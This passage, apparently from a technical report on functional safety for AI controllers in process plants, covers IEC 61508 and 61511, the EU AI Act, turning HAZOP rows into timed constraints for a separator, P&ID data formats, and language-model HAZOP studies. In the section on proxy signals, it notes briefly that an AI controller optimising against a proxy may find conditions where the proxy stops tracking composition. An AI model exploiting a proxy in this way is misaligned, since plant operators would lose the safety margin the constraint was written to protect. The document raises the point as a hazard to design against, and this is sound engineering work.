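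The draft of part 3, which covers software, is less clear. In the version that the British standards body BSI published for comment, the scope lists classes I, II and III together and sets no separate condition for class II. The sentence is garbled, so this may be a drafting error. IEC's 2026 summary of the new part 1 mentions a clarification on AI but doesn't give the final wording. Including class III in the scope would make little practical difference, because the methods would still be missing.

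Neither version would directly govern the separator's setpoint controller, because IEC 61508 applies to safety-related systems and the controller isn't one. The new clause matters for AI at levels A and B, and for an AI controller if engineers want to credit the controller itself with more risk reduction than the limit of ten allows.

Sources give different dates for the third edition, partly because the dates refer to different stages. The international vote on the draft of part 1 closed on 9 May 2025. DIN, the German standards body, released a German version of the same draft, dated December 2025, and accepted objections until 28 January 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page by a British industry group, puts the draft for vote in early 2026 and the finished edition in early 2027. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by a consultancy, also gives 2027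 as the expected year for the main parts. One catalogue lists a publication date of 7 September 2026 for part 1 but marks it as unpublished.

The latest stage shown in IEC's entries is final approval, for which IEC registered part 3 on 1 June 2026. The entries for parts 1 and 3 give 13 November 2026 as the close of voting and still describe the new editions as in development. That leaves only a few weeks to publish them before the end of the year, so in December 2026 engineers should work from the 2010 edition unless IEC's catalogue already offers the new one.

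TS 22440 is further behind. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists part 3, a collection of examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project intended for use with the functional safety standards. Nothing indicates that any part will be published by December 2026. If the third edition appears first, its rule for class II will refer to requirements that are not yet final.

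The specification may eventually be useful for AI outside the SIS too. BSI reports that a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, and its scope again includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. A runtime filter would fit this description. The Gofore article is sceptical about progress on AI inside safety functions. It expects the subject to be ready at about the time an app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and it finds no settled answer to how much statistical testing is enough.

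### Formal methods and the SIL

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating and proving properties of software. For specifying safety software, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 Part 3 makes no recommendation about them at SIL 1, recommends them at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. It grades formal proof for verification the same way. Developers can depart from a highly recommended technique if they use an accepted alternative or justify their choice to the assessor. The same edition advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above.

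According to IEC's summary, the new part 3 clarifies the requirements for formal methods in every phase of the software's life and refers to IEC TS 61508-3-2, a 2024 technical specification. The summary does not mention any change to the SIL at which those requirements apply. Process plants rarely have SIL 4 functions, so few engineers who write trips will be under strong pressure to use formal methods. A runtime filter in the basic process control system has no SIL, so its designers can decide whether to use them.

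A proof about software also covers less than Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to prove. It could show that the filter never passes on a setpoint below 40%. Proving that 40% leaves enough liquid above the outlet requires a model of the plant, because that depends on the vessel.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which probably exclude most AI controllers in chemical works and refineries. An AI system can be high-risk as a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, if EU product law requires an independent body to assess that product. It can also be high-risk as a safety component in the operation of certain infrastructure, including the supply of gas, electricity, heating and water. Chemical production is not on that list, but a gas terminal that feeds a public network might be. Whether the terminal's controller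 is high-risk would then depend on what counts as a safety component. The legal definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a controller that moves valves. However, an explanatory recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function, and the controller that runs the process hardly fits that description. An AI that decides when to trip the process would be classed as high-risk much more readily.

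Apart from the Act, the EU's Seveso III directive requires operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to prevent major accidents, whatever kind of controller they use. Gofore points out that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, so conforming to it does not automatically satisfy a legal requirement.

### Whether AI outside the SIS needs a new rule

Engineers can read the lack of specific rules as deliberate, and argue that an AI controller needs none if it stays outside the SIS. IEC 61511 makes almost no assumptions about what happens inside the basic process control system. It limits how much engineers may trust that system and requires an independent SIS that should act however the control system fails. If the separator's trip closes the shutdown valve at 15%, it does so whether a stuck valve, a tired operator or a neural network drained the vessel. For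 decades, plants have also let advanced process control software write setpoints without giving it a SIL.

But the floor of 10⁻⁵ per hour concerns failures, and an AI controller can create demands without failing. If its developers trained it to keep the separator near 40%, every component works as designed, yet the trip has to act more often. TR 5469 gives a similar example for level C. A controller that directs many loops could also create demands in several vessels at once. Operators would then have to handle several alarms together, and the LOPA would not account for this because it usually covers one scenario at a time.

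IEC 61511 deals with part of this problem by requiring plants to compare the actual number of demands on a trip with the number assumed when they set its SIL. This comparison is slow to reveal a change when demands are rare. Suppose the LOPA assumed one demand every ten years and the AI controller raises this to one every two years. The trip must then prevent five times as many accidents, but there is a 37% chance of no demands in the first two years. Alarms are more frequent than trips, so counting how often the level falls below 30% would reveal the change sooner.

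The second reading describes the hazard better, but the SIS itself doesn't necessarily need new rules. A trip with the right SIL will also protect the separator from an AI controller, provided that the LOPA used the right demand rate. The standards give no method for estimating that rate before a trained controller has run on the plant. TR 5469 calls only for an "appropriate set of requirements" for class II technology at level C, which the engineers on each project have to work out. For the separator, the safest approach is to assume the worst behaviour the constraints allow, which is continuous operation at 40%, and to set the trip's SIL for the resulting number of demands.

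## Getting plant drawings and hazard records into machine-readable form

The constraint G ( L < 30 → F[0,60] L ≥ 30 ) refers to the separator's level, but the separator has two level transmitters, one for the control loop and one for the trip. A program can't evaluate the formula until an engineer has decided which of them supplies L. Each symbol in a constraint needs an identifier that leads to exactly one signal, along with that signal's unit, range and location. Plants already give every vessel, valve and instrument a code of its own, called a tag. With invented tags, the separator's symbols could look like this:

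| Symbol | Tag | Meaning | Unit and range | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | LT-101 | Level reading for control | 0–100% | Separator V-101 |
| T | LT-102 | Level reading for the trip | 0–100% | V-101, on its own connection |
| S | LC-101 | Level setpoint | 0–100%, of which the AI may use 40–60% | Control system |
| X | LV-101 | Position of the level valve | 0–100% open | Between V-101 and low-pressure vessel V-102 |

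The range matters because two signals in the same unit can give different values for the same level. If LT-102 covered only the lower half of LT-101's range, 15% on LT-102 would be 7.5% on LT-101. The trip would then act 12.5 seconds before gas breaks through instead of 50, and a program that compared only the units would not detect the mismatch.

A reading can also differ from the quantity it measures. In *An Automated System for Batch Hazard and Operability Studies*, Palmer and Chung describe a program that looks for hazards in operating procedures. Their example gives separate names to the amount of liquid in a reactor and the level reading. The hazard in the separator depends on the actual amount of liquid, but a runtime filter has only the reading, which stops tracking the liquid when a transmitter sticks.

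### What a P&ID contains

Most of the identifiers come from the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), the drawing that a HAZOP team works through. It shows the vessels, pumps, valves, pipes and instruments in one part of the plant and how they connect. A symbol's shape indicates the type of equipment, and the text beside it gives the tag. The drawing usually shows pipes as solid lines and signals as dashed lines. The lines are not drawn to scale, so nobody can calculate a flow from their lengths.

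An engineer can work from a PDF of this drawing, but a program can only search its text and can't follow the pipes. The shutdown valve is drawn as a few short strokes near the text "XV-102". Nothing in the file records that the strokes form a valve, that the text is its tag, or that a pipe leads from it to the level valve. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) describes updating and searching P&IDs in such formats as laborious and error-prone. Many older drawings exist only on paper or as scans, and companies often exchange newer ones as PDFs even when the original is structured data.

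### Exchange formats

DEXPI (Data Exchange in the Process Industry) is a vendor-neutral format for the content of P&IDs. According to the OPC Foundation's *DEXPI Information Model overview*, it covers the plant's breakdown into sections, its equipment, piping and instruments, and the connections between them. DEXPI takes its definitions from ISO 15926, a family of standards for information about process plants over their whole life. ISO 15926 supplies a general data model and a library of terms, and DEXPI specifies which of these a P&ID needs and how to write them to a file. The first release appeared in 2016. *DEXPI 2.0* (2025) describes a version that adds process flow diagrams, which are simpler drawings of the main equipment and streams.

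DEXPI (2014), an early proposal for the instrument data, gave each instrument function a unique number, a category, a location and a class for its relevance to safety. These entries would identify LT-102 as part of a trip but would not include the trip's 15% setpoint.

Three other formats cover related engineering data. CFIHOS (Capital Facilities Information Handover Specification) standardises the equipment data and documents that contractors hand over to a plant's owner. CAEX (Computer Aided Engineering Exchange) is a general format for hierarchies of engineering objects, and IEC 62424 uses it to pass control requirements from P&ID software to control engineering software. AutomationML combines CAEX with other formats for geometry and control logic.

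| Format | What it encodes | What the separator's constraints still need |
|---|---|---|
| DEXPI | Equipment, piping, instruments and their connections | Trip settings, valve stroke times, flow through the valves |
| CFIHOS | Equipment classes, properties, units and required documents | Trip logic, stroke times measured in service, response of the level |
| CAEX | Objects with attributes, and links between them | An agreed meaning for each attribute, and all plant behaviour |
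| AutomationML | CAEX structure plus geometry and control logic | Hydraulic behaviour, and trip settings if the exported logic omits them |

Engineers have to get the missing numbers from other sources. For the separator, the SRS gives the 15% trip point, a maintenance test gives the shutdown valve's stroke time (how long it takes to close), and a flow calculation or plant test gives the flow rate through the level valve, ten litres a second. They also have to check that the numbers are consistent with each other. Schweidtmann (2026), in *ChemE-as-Code*, points out that a DEXPI file can be valid even if the HAZOP no longer matches it.

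### The separator as a graph

Once the drawing is in DEXPI, a program can turn it into a graph, which consists of nodes and the connections between them. *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)* (2025) does this with nodes for equipment, piping and instruments, and its graph even divides a pump into its chamber, its moving part and two nozzles. A coarser graph is enough for the separator. It includes one item that earlier descriptions of the vessel left out, a bypass with the hand valve HV-103, which lets operators drain the separator while technicians repair the level valve:

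```
Pipes
V-101  → XV-102 → LV-101 → V-102
         XV-102 → HV-103 → V-102
V-102  → relief valve

Signals
LT-101 → LC-101     → LV-101
LT-102 → trip logic → XV-102
```

To find how high pressure can reach the low-pressure vessel, the program starts at V-101, follows every pipe and records each route that ends at V-102. In Cypher, a common query language for graphs, this takes one line:

```
MATCH p = ({tag:'V-101'})-[:PIPE*]-({tag:'V-102'}) RETURN p
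```

The query ignores flow arrows and valve positions because gas can flow backwards and someone can open a closed valve. It returns two paths, one through the level valve, LV-101, and one through the bypass. Both pass through XV-102, so the trip can block both. An AI controller that closes LV-101 doesn't necessarily stop the outflow, because the bypass path goes around that valve.

A complete search would cover every sheet of the drawing and start from every source whose maximum pressure exceeds the design pressure of V-102, not just from the separator. A drain line from another high-pressure vessel may arrive through an off-page connector, a symbol that marks where a pipe continues on another sheet, and the query misses it if nobody has joined the two sheets. A leak inside a heat exchanger can also connect two systems that the graph shows as separate.

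### How well programs read old drawings

If the plant has only PDFs or scans, engineers can redraw them in P&ID software or have a program digitize them. Researchers usually evaluate such programs on how well they detect symbols, text and lines. Detecting a line gives its position in the image, but the query depends on which two items the line connects. Stürmer, Graumann and Koch note in *Transforming Engineering Diagrams* (2024) that most earlier work did not evaluate connections.

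One study compared two approaches on 12 real drawings of a nuclear reactor design. The first detects symbols, text and lines separately, then assembles them into a graph. The second is a neural network that predicts symbols and connections together. In *SynthPID*, Prasad and Mahapatra (2026) trained a similar network on 665 artificial drawings and tested it on the same 12 real ones. In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026), Zhu, Duong and colleagues used a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, on two other drawings.

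| Study and method | Symbols or tags | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Stürmer and colleagues, separate steps | 77.0% | 45.9% |
| Stürmer and colleagues, joint network | 73.1% | 75.5% |
| Prasad and Mahapatra, artificial drawings only | 64.2% | 63.8% |
| Prasad and Mahapatra, real drawings added | 71.3% | 72.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues, nitrogen plant | 100% | 80.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues, flue gas plant | 99.7% | 74.1% |

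The first four rows give average precision, which falls when the program misses real items or reports items that aren't there. The last two give the share of tags and connections the program got right, so they can't be compared directly with the first four.

The 12 reactor drawings are a weak basis for conclusions about process plants. They contain no dashed lines, so the scores are little evidence of how well the networks read signal connections on real drawings. Prasad and Mahapatra also generated their artificial drawings from the same 12 drawings they used for testing. Their network was therefore trained on variations of the test layouts and may do worse on an unfamiliar plant. Real plant drawings are often messier too. *Case Study* (2025), on digitizing gas plants, warns that handwritten notes and differences in drawing style can reduce accuracy.

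Zhu and colleagues get almost every tag right, and their connection scores look respectable, but the model that produces the connections does not use the drawing. It infers the probable connections from the list of tags, a short description of the process and a document of common design rules. Without this extra knowledge, it found only 50% and 38% of the connections. A model that worked directly from the images, with the process description, found 60% and 67%. Inference from design rules is useful for a first draft, but it seems the wrong method for hazard analysis because it reproduces the connections plants normally have, and engineers search the graph partly to find unusual ones.

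Even 80.6% leaves about ten of the nitrogen plant's 53 connections wrong or missing. The two paths in the separator contain five pipe connections, and a program with an independent 80% chance of getting each one right would get all five right only about a third of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the improvement would have to be large before an engineer could skip checking each connection.

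If the program misses the pipe from XV-102 to HV-103, the query returns a single path, and the engineer assumes that at most ten litres a second can leave the separator. The 60-second bound in the constraint depends on this figure. If the bypass is open and passes another ten litres a second, the level falls from 30% to the trip point in 37.5 seconds, while the formula still allows time for the level to recover. The SIS then has 25 seconds instead of 50 before gas breaks through. A misplaced connection could be worse. If the real bypass started upstream of the shutdown valve and the program attached it downstream, the graph would wrongly show that the trip closes off the bypass.

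### Vocabularies for HAZOP records

HAZOP software often stores its tables in proprietary formats. *Open Data Schema For Process Safety Applications* reports that engineers have to enter the same data several times and can't compare studies because the studies are structured differently. Even an exported table is mostly free text. One row may contain "LV sticks open" and another "level control failure", and a program can't determine whether they describe the same event.

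An ontology addresses this by defining types of things and the relations allowed between them. Single, Schmidt and Denecke (2020), in *Ontology-based computer aid for the automation of HAZOP studies*, built one to generate HAZOP tables automatically. It distinguishes deviations, causes, "super causes" behind the causes, effects, consequences and safeguards. It also describes the substance, equipment, process and circumstances such as an ignition source. *A novel knowledge graph development for industry design* (2021), which covers a coal liquefaction process, divides HAZOP reports into causes, deviations, middle events, consequences and suggestions. The Scenario Object Model in *Standardization Process Safety Analysis Information Based on Knowledge Ontology* uses a third structure.

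The first two vocabularies share causes, deviations and consequences, which are standard columns of a HAZOP table, but overlap much less on the rest. The separator's HAZOP row lists the burst vessel as a consequence, but Single and colleagues treat a rupture as an effect and the release that follows as the consequence. In the coal vocabulary, a low level can be a middle event as well as a deviation. The most dangerous mismatch is between "safeguard" and "suggestion", because a suggestion can be an alarm that the team wants installed. A program that imports it as a safeguard would credit an alarm that may not exist.

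A shared vocabulary wouldn't make the records consistent either, because different teams produce different HAZOP reports for the same process. The main categories in these two vocabularies also don't include a time or a trip setting. For a single plant, it is probably enough to link each cause and safeguard to a tag, mark whether the safeguard is installed, and keep the original sentence so that a person can check the link.

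### Checks before writing constraints

The first check is whether every tag in the HAZOP, the SRS and the table of operating limits appears on a P&ID, and whether every trip on the P&ID appears in the SRS. If the HAZOP calls the separator's trip "LSLL-101" and the drawing shows only LT-102 for that trip, an engineer has to find out whether these are two names for one device or somebody removed a device. A program that picks the most similar tag would choose LT-101, which belongs to the control loop.

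The second check compares units and ranges. It should catch a pressure limit that is measured from atmospheric pressure in one document and from vacuum in another, a difference of about one bar. For level transmitters, it must also compare the heights that correspond to 0% and 100%, because a mismatch doesn't show in the percentages alone.

Software can run many such checks, but only for errors that somebody thought of. Schweidtmann tested this on an ammonia plant that AI agents had designed and no independent engineer had reviewed. The platform's 466 rules caught all 19 faults he planted with the rules in mind. A separate AI session then planted 12 faults without seeing the rules, and the checks identified only four, including a mistyped relief valve tag and a trip that shared its transmitter with the control loop. For five others, they reported only that something had changed. The checks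 missed the other three, including a let-down valve, which releases fluid to a lower pressure, that now failed open instead of closed. With the same error in the separator, LV-101 would open and drain the vessel if it lost its air supply, while the constraints assume that it closes.

The last check is a walk-down, in which engineers take the drawings into the plant and follow the pipes. It is slow, but only this check can reveal an error that all the documents share, for example because the drawings predate a modification. At the separator, the engineers would confirm that the bypass joins downstream of XV-102, that LT-102 has its own connection to the vessel and that LV-101 is built to close when it loses air. They should also follow every branch off these pipes, including any missing from the graph, because the query can't return a path through a pipe that nobody drew. The trip setting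 isn't visible from outside, so they have to read it from the SIS configuration and compare it with the 15% in the SRS.

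## Translating HAZOP rows into timed constraints

Once each tag maps to exactly one signal, an engineer can work through the HAZOP table row by row. For each row, the engineer names the signal, replaces the guide word with a threshold, identifies the hazardous state and calculates how long the process takes to reach it. The engineer then decides whether the AI controller, the SIS or the operator must satisfy the constraint, and records the assumptions with a link to the row. The separator's "less level" row is a convenient place to start because nearly all the numbers already exist.

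### From "less level" to a threshold

The AI's constraint uses L, the reading for control, while the trip keeps its own reading, T.

The guide word "less" has no size. The plant documents offer three candidates: 30%, where the alarm sounds; 15%, where the trip acts; and 5%, where gas breaks through. Only 5% marks a physical hazard, but a limit of 5% would let the AI controller set off the trip, and a limit of 15% would let it hover just above the trip point. With a limit of 30%, it should cause neither trips nor alarms:

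G ( L ≥ 30 )

The setpoint range of 40% to 60% still applies. Without it, the AI could hold the level at 31%, and a stuck valve would then drain the vessel to 5% in 130 seconds.

The hazardous state is a separator level of 5%, at which gas breaks through to the low-pressure vessel. An engineer can define breakthrough by the separator's level alone. The HAZOP row instead lists the later bursting of the low-pressure vessel, which also depends on that vessel's relief valve and on how long the gas flows.

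### How much time the process allows

From a level of 50%, the separator's process safety time is 225 seconds (45 percentage points at 0.2 points a second). *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, splits this at the trip point into a time to trip of 175 seconds and an available response time of 50 seconds for the SIF.

Confusing these figures would be dangerous. If a shutdown valve takes 60 seconds to close, gas would break through ten seconds before it had closed, even though the valve seems fast compared with 225 seconds.

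The times also depend on where the level starts and how many valves are open. The following table assumes no inflow, and that the bypass valve HV-103 passes as much liquid as the level valve:

| Situation | Fall in level | Failure to breakthrough | Trip point to breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 50%, bypass closed | 0.2% a second | 225 s | 50 s |
| Start at 40%, bypass closed | 0.2% a second | 175 s | 50 s |
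| Start at 50%, bypass open | 0.4% a second | 112.5 s | 25 s |
| Start at 40%, bypass open | 0.4% a second | 87.5 s | 25 s |

EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an industrial equipment users' association, adds that the SIS should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. The SIS therefore has less than 25 seconds unless the plant can rule out an open bypass. If it needs 20 seconds in total, the level falls from 15% to 7% in the worst case and the gas stays in the separator.

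### Who must satisfy the constraint

The SIS has to close XV-102 in time after T reaches 15%, and the SRS specifies the details of that trip logic. The operator might stop the outflow between the alarm and the trip, but a constraint can't enforce that. The engineer should record the operator's response as an expectation and write the other constraints so that they don't depend on it.

The AI controller can't keep the level above 30% if the level valve sticks or somebody opens the bypass, so the constraint is provable only under conditions that exclude these cases. Let A stand for three of these conditions: LV-101 follows its command, HV-103 is closed, and LT-101 reads within two points of the actual level. Normal operation needs no condition on the inflow, because closing LV-101 stops the level from falling even if nothing flows in.

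The obvious formula is "if A always holds, then L is always at least 30". On a record of a whole year, however, a valve that sticks in December makes the first half false, and the formula is then satisfied even if the AI let the level drop to 20% in March. A better version looks only at the recent past:

G ( H[0,600] A → L ≥ 30 )

H stands for "historically", and H[0,600] A means that A has held throughout the last 600 seconds. The ten minutes allow the level to recover after a repair. With the usual inflow of five litres a second and the outlet closed, the level rises from 5% to 30% in 250 seconds. If the inflow stays low for longer, the engineers should treat the recovery as a startup, which has its own constraints.

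The finished record could look like this, with an invented row number:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | HAZOP node 3, row 7, revision C, "less level" |
| Cause | LV-101 sticks open while the inflow stops |
| Hazardous state | Level at 5%, gas enters V-102 |
| Process safety time | 225 s from 50%; 87.5 s in the worst case |
| AI controller | G ( H[0,600] A → L ≥ 30 ) |
| SIS | XV-102 closed less than 25 s after T reaches 15% |
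| Operator | Expected to stop the outflow after the alarm; no credit taken |
| Assumptions | The three conditions in A; LT-102 reads correctly; XV-102 closes tightly; no other outlet |

The link to the row and its revision lets a later engineer find the constraint when somebody changes the row. Most of the assumptions don't appear in the HAZOP, and they take up as much space as the formulas.

### Earlier routes from hazards to formal conditions

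Engineers have tried to connect hazard studies with formal methods since at least the 1990s. In *The application of HAZOP studies to integrated requirements models for control systems*, Fencott and Hebbron (1995) modelled a control system's requirements with diagrams and a process algebra, which describes a system as processes exchanging messages. They then applied HAZOP guide words to the model. In the separator, applying "no" to the message from LT-101 to the level controller would give "no level reading". Fencott and Hebbron found that how a team interprets the model strongly affects whether the team produces meaningful deviations.

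This approach could be useful for the connection between the AI controller and the level loop, where a setpoint may be missing, late or wrong. But the algebra it uses, the Calculus of Communicating Systems, has no clock in its basic form, so it can express that the trip follows the low level but not that it follows within 25 seconds.

In *Safety Verification Conditions for Software-Intensive Critical Systems*, Wong (1998) starts from a hazard and derives conditions that software must satisfy, as plant engineers need to do. In his hypothetical example, the hazard is that a chemical factory's information system displays an invalid reactor temperature. One requirement is that the system updates the display within 200 milliseconds of receiving a new reading. Software can meet this requirement and still show an old temperature as current, because the requirement doesn't cover what happens when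 readings stop arriving. Wong therefore adds that the display must change to "unavailable" before the value becomes stale.

He describes a "semantic gap" between the terms users use to define a hazard and those developers use to write software. The HAZOP team at the separator worries about gas in the wrong vessel, while the runtime filter receives only numbers such as L, T and X. If a data connection fails and L freezes at 50%, the filter still evaluates G(L ≥ 30) as satisfied while the vessel empties. The filter therefore also needs a limit on the age of each reading. After ten seconds without an update, the actual level could be two percentage points lower than the last value, or four with the bypass open.

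To find such conditions, Wong assumes that the hazard has occurred and reasons backwards until the assumption leads to a contradiction. For the separator, suppose that gas breaks through at time t, after the vessel started with a level above 15%. The level falls by at most 0.4% a second, so it passed 15% at least 25 seconds before t. If LT-102 reads correctly, the trip started then. If XV-102 closed less than 25 seconds later and doesn't leak, the outflow stopped before t and the level can't have reached 5%. This contradicts the assumption that gas broke through, so the hazard can't occur under these conditions. Each "if" in the argument goes into the record as an assumption or a constraint. Wong developed the method largely because ordinary fault trees, which combine causes with "and" and "or", don't express order or delay well.

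He begins with a list of hazards and their causes, so his method doesn't supply missing thresholds, but simulation can help with those. Janošovský, Labovský and Jelemenský (2016), in *Automated Model-based HAZOP Study in Process Hazard Analysis*, connected a HAZOP program to a commercial process simulator and tested an ammonia plant. They varied the feed temperature by up to 30% above and below its design value of 250 °C. A moderate decrease did little harm, but a decrease of about 18%, to roughly 205 °C, extinguished the reaction and cut ammonia production by 99.5%. A HAZOP team that records only "less temperature" would miss this sudden change.

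According to the paper, a mathematical model can add both the size and the duration of a deviation to a HAZOP. But the paper's results table gives only sizes, so an engineer would still have to simulate how long the reactor tolerates cold feed. The paper also warns that uncertain model inputs can strongly affect the results. An engineer therefore shouldn't set a limit at 206 °C just because the simulated reaction dies out at 205 °C.

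### Rows that resist translation

Many rows lack a signal, a number or a single cause. The engineer can use a proxy (a measurable signal that tracks the missing one) or rely on an assumption that somebody checks by other means. If neither is good enough, the record should list the hazard and state that it has no constraint. Leaving the row out would make it look as if the team had never found the hazard.

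**"Other than composition".** No instrument on the separator measures the liquid's composition. Suppose that both level transmitters weigh the column of liquid and are calibrated for 700 kilograms per cubic metre. If the vessel fills with water, at 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, both read too high. When T shows 15%, the actual level is 10.5%, and the SIS has 27.5 seconds before breakthrough instead of 50. With the bypass open, it has less than 14 seconds but needs 20.

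In distillation, engineers often use temperature at a known pressure as a proxy for composition. This works for the mixtures they expect, but an unexpected third substance can break the relation, a case covered by the guide word "other than". An AI controller that optimises against the proxy may also find conditions in which temperature no longer tracks composition. For the separator, assuming a density and checking it with a daily laboratory sample is reasonable, but the record should show a gap for the hours between samples. A level instrument that doesn't depend on density would close most of this gap.

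**"Reverse flow".** A flow meter may not register liquid moving backwards, but pressure provides a good proxy. If the pressure in the separator, P1, is higher than the pressure in the low-pressure vessel, P2, liquid has no reason to flow back, apart from a small effect of height. Both paths between the vessels pass through XV-102, so one constraint covers them:

G ( XV-102 not closed → P1 − P2 ≥ 0.5 )

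The pressures are in bar. If each transmitter can be wrong by 0.2 bar, the difference can be wrong by 0.4 bar, so 0.5 leaves a little room. The constraint is still worth writing if the line has a check valve, which lets fluid through in only one direction. Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, lists over-reliance on check valves among the most frequent design errors in a database of 1,000 incidents.

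When a HAZOP row gives "operator error" as a cause, no sensor can detect the error as such, so the engineer can list what an operator could do at this node instead. An operator could open HV-103, switch the level loop to manual or enter a wrong setpoint. The control system records the last two. HV-103 is a hand valve without a position sensor, so the SIS constraint should assume that it may be open at any time, as the 25-second limit already does.

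The AI's constraint can't use this worst case, because the AI has no control over HV-103. The constraint has to assume that the valve is closed, and the plant has to support that assumption with a lock and a permit for opening it. The filter can also check the valve indirectly. If LV-101 is closed and the level still falls, liquid is leaving by another path, and the filter can stop relying on A and alert the operator.

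The trip doesn't act if LV-101 sticks open while LT-102 is stuck at 50%. Teams often leave such combinations of failures out of a HAZOP because their number grows very quickly. But some failures that seem coincidental have a single cause. Water in the separator makes both transmitters read incorrectly, and a power failure can affect several vessels. A team that examines one section of the plant at a time may miss events like these, so the consultancy Primatech recommends "global nodes" for them.

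When two failures really are independent, a constraint can often detect the first before the second happens. The filter can compare L with T and raise an alarm if they differ by more than five points for a minute. But while the separator runs steadily at 50%, a transmitter stuck at 50% still reads correctly, and the difference appears only when the level moves. An AI controller that varies the setpoint between 40% and 60% would therefore help reveal the fault. When both failures have occurred, neither the AI nor the trip can stop the outflow, and the engineer should record a gap and pass the combination to the LOPA.

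Some HAZOP rows describe consequences only in words. Suppose the row for "more level" lists only "possible liquid carry-over". This doesn't specify a hazardous state, so the engineer can't calculate a time. It could also invalidate an earlier assumption, since narrowing the setpoint range to between 50% and 60% was safe only if a high level causes no hazard of its own. The engineer should ask the process engineers at what level liquid enters the gas outlet. If the vessel drawing gives 90%, a surge of 15 litres a second with the outlet closed raises the level from 60% to 90% in 100 seconds, and the engineer can treat the row like any other. Without an answer, the row remains a gap. Inventing a limit of 80% would be worse, because later readers would assume it had been calculated.

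### Starting from control actions instead

A HAZOP team starts with a process deviation and looks for its causes, whereas system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. Analysts then identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard in a particular situation, and write constraints to prevent them. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and other established tools rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete. Leveson developed STPA, so she isn't a neutral judge, but her criticism fits AI controllers fairly well because they can create extra demands on a trip without any component failing.

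STPA considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For changes to the separator's setpoint, they could lead to the following constraints:

| Type of unsafe action | Example | Constraint on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided when necessary | The AI leaves the setpoint at 40% after a low alarm | The setpoint returns to at least 50% within ten minutes |
| Provided when unsafe | The AI lowers the setpoint while technicians test the trip | The setpoint doesn't fall while the trip is out of service |
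| Wrong time or order | The AI lowers the setpoint again before the level has settled | The level is within two points of the setpoint before each reduction |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The AI keeps lowering the setpoint | The setpoint stays at or above 40% |

The "less level" row, with its stuck valve, is unlikely to lead a team to the first three constraints. But STPA doesn't provide the numbers, and a team that focuses on commands may think less about water in the liquid. For an AI controller on an existing plant, it makes sense to take the hazardous states from the HAZOP and use STPA to analyze the commands the AI can give.

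### How complete HAZOPs are

Neither a runtime filter nor a formal proof can reveal that a HAZOP row is missing. The best figures on how often this matters come from Duguid's database of 1,000 incidents, where an unsatisfactory or absent HAZOP played a part in 38% of cases. The share fell from 60% in 1940–1969 to 27% in 2000–2005. Since the 1970s it has fallen from 40% to 15% in the petroleum industry, but only from 45% to 43% in the chemical industry.

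These figures don't measure what fraction of hazards a typical HAZOP misses, because they combine cases with a poor study and cases with no study, and the database contains no plants that avoided incidents. The first and last periods also include fewer incidents than the decades between them. However, Duguid estimates that an adequate HAZOP would have found 70% of the design errors in the incidents with inadequate safety design, which suggests that many failures result from how teams apply the method.

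Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, similarly claims that a team finds most scenarios, and nearly all the major ones, if it has an experienced leader, expert members and current drawings, and studies startup, shutdown and online maintenance separately. It says that where its own studies missed scenarios, the client had usually refused to study startup and similar operations. The consultancy has an interest in this explanation, but 45% of the incidents in Duguid's data happened outside normal operation, which supports the emphasis on unusual operations. In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) also holds the study leader mainly responsible for quality, but warns that weaknesses in the organisation can spoil the result.

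Even a hazard that the team discussed may be absent from the table. *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a 1990s survey of ten offshore operating companies by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, found three levels of recording. Some companies recorded an entry for every guide word, others recorded only the hazards, and a small minority recorded only the items that required action. In a table that lists only actions, the separator's "less level" row could be missing because the alarm and the trip were already in the design. An engineer who derives constraints from such a table would get none for the vessel's most important hazard. Before starting, the engineer should find out how the team kept its records and check that every trip in the SRS has a matching row.

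### Language models as authors of HAZOP rows

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) report that large language models produced about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. They had too few industrial HAZOPs to compare the rows with, so they relied on expert judgement and comparisons between workflows. An engineer who spent five minutes checking each row would need almost 17 hours to review them all.

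Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, compared generated tables with one that experts had prepared. They gave the same P&ID and prompt to four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' table, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A high similarity score is poor evidence of validity because small differences in wording can reverse the meaning. For example, "LV-101 sticks open" and "LV-101 sticks closed" differ in one word, but only the first drains the separator.

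The models also tended to suggest procedural safeguards, such as telling an operator to check something. These are hard to translate, because a program can't enforce them and they get little credit in a LOPA. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably produce more valid scenarios.

Results from the car industry suggest that some of the weaknesses persist. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on 3,000 industrial cases of automotive hazard analysis. The models often wrote plausible descriptions of hazards, but the best score for assigning the risk class was 0.261 out of 1. They left out critical details of the situation and misjudged how well a driver could control it. Process plants use different risk classes, but an engineer setting a time limit also needs details of the situation, such as whether the bypass is open.

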